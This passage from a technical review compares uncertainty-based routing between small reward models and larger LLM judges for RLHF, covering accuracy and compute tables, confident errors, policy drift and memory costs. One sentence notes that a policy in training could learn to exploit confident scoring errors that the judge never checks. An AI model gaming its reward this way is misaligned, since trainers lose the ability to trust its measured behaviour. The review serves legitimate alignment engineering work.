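Wu and colleagues first trained the quick verdict on 20,000 preference pairs, then trained the reasoning with GRPO. The model reasons only if two measures are both below their averages for correctly judged training pairs. The first is the gap between the probabilities of A and B, and the second is low when too much probability goes to irrelevant tokens.

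| Benchmark | Quick verdict only | Always reasoning | Reasoning when uncertain | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 39.1% | 44.0% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 22.3% | 35.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| Average | 77.6% | 84.2% | 84.3% | 22.5% | 27.1% |

These figures are for the 8B version, and the savings are relative to always reasoning. A quick verdict took 0.12 seconds and reasoning took 27 seconds, so nearly all the time went to the 61% of cases in which the model reasoned. On RewardBench, the expected-time formula predicts 11.5 seconds per case, close to the 11.9 seconds Wu and colleagues measured.

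The rule is cautious, since using only the gap between A and B would have saved 41% of tokens on average and lowered average accuracy by about 0.2 points. Extra reasoning also doesn't always improve the verdict. On JudgeBench, it corrected the quick verdict in 25.7% of cases but replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one in 18.1%.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, found a similar trade-off with a 14B model. It averaged 76.8% on the same three benchmarks when it gave quick verdicts, 82.9% when it always reasoned and 81.1% when it reasoned only in uncertain cases.

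Both teams tested accuracy on fixed pairs and did not use these models to train policies. The time savings could be smaller in training, because Wu and colleagues timed one case at a time and a batch can't finish until its slowest judgement does. Comparing every pair within groups of eight would produce 3,584 pairs from 1,024 rollouts. A model that reasoned about 61% of those pairs would write about 2,190 judgements, more than twice the number of rollouts.

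### How much the judge still has to do

The share p depends on how good the cheap scorer is at the task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) paired JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities without writing any text, with GPT-6. On 1,610 held-out pairs, the combination sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of its fee. On two new sets of harder questions, it sent 74% to GPT-6 and matched its accuracy, but saved only a quarter of the fee.

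A very weak first scorer saves almost no calls to the larger judge. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) tested an 8B model that scored close to chance on several benchmarks. Keeping 97% of the stronger judge's accuracy required sending it 92% to 100% of cases, and choosing those cases by confidence worked about as well as choosing them at random.

The larger judge also has to be right where the smaller scorer is wrong. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) shows that the advantage of confidence-based routing over random routing depends on how much better the confidence score separates right from wrong answers for the first model than for the later models. If both models fail on the same hard cases, passing them on uses more compute and changes little.

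A simpler rule may be enough when the aim is only to pick the best answer. Shewale and colleagues combined a 4-bit 0.6B reward model with an 8B one to choose among 32 answers. Sending the 8B model the 25.3% of comparisons with the smallest score differences, relative to quantisation noise, recovered 84% of the accuracy gap between the two models with about half the scoring compute. A top-k rule, which rescores only the leading candidates, did at least as well at every budget. But GRPO also trains on the poor answers, so a top-k rule could leave errors in their scores.

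### Confident errors

A wrong score with low uncertainty never reaches the judge. Wu and colleagues measured how often this happened with their 8B model. Reasoning would have corrected 1,523 of the model's quick verdicts, and the program sent 1,459 of those (95.8%) for reasoning. It missed the other 64, or 0.44% of all cases. The model reasoned on 61% of cases, and choosing that share at random would have caught only about 930 of the 1,523 errors.

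Such errors are more common when the worse answer is more elaborately written. Among verdicts to which JEV gave at least 90% confidence, Li and colleagues found errors in 7.9% of these pairs, compared with 1.5% of easy pairs. They measured these rates on fixed answers, but a policy in training could learn to exploit such errors because the larger judge never checks them.

The reward model's size and starting point may matter more than the choice of uncertainty method. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several methods and found that these two factors had the largest effects.

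### A changing policy

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model fitted to the original policy's answers is generally no longer the best fit once the policy has changed, even with unlimited training data. The uncertainty estimate can become outdated in the same way.

If the small model is uncertain about the new answers, p rises and scoring becomes slower but stays accurate. It is worse if the model scores them wrongly with low uncertainty. The 8B science probe came close to this when it scored every answer in the saved groups above 0.95. A rule that sent only answers with scores near 0.5 to a judge would have sent none of them.

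Xu and colleagues tested part of this. Their model's uncertainty was higher on the two benchmarks than on data like its training set, and its accuracy was lower on the more uncertain pairs. But they didn't measure whether uncertainty still predicted errors as the policy changed, and their training runs lasted only 76 batches.

A team can check the small model's confident scores by also sending the judge a random 1% of those pairs. In Xu and colleagues' setup, that would add about 13 calls per batch. If the judge disagrees with the small model more often as training goes on, the team can lower the threshold or retrain the small model on the judge's verdicts. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) describes a router that chooses among several reward models and updates itself during training. Its experiments used online DPO instead of PPO. Online DPO trains directly on preferred and rejected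 answers.

### Memory for two models

If the judge runs locally, its weights take up the same amount of GPU memory whether it scores 1% of rollouts or all of them, and the small model's weights need additional memory. A team can keep the judge in main memory between uses, but then has to load it onto the GPU in almost every step.

Xu and colleagues avoided this by calling DeepSeek-R1 remotely. It has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would take 671 GB, more than the 640 GB on all eight of their GPUs. They still used two of the eight GPUs for the small model. They therefore didn't test the method with both models on a team's own hardware. An on-demand service would, however, let several training runs share one judge.

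The fast-slow model needs only one set of weights, about 16 GB for the 8B version. It can also reuse the key-value cache from its quick verdict, which cut the wait for the first reasoning token from 94 to 36 milliseconds. That makes little difference to a judgement that takes 27 seconds, so the main benefit of using a single model is saving memory.
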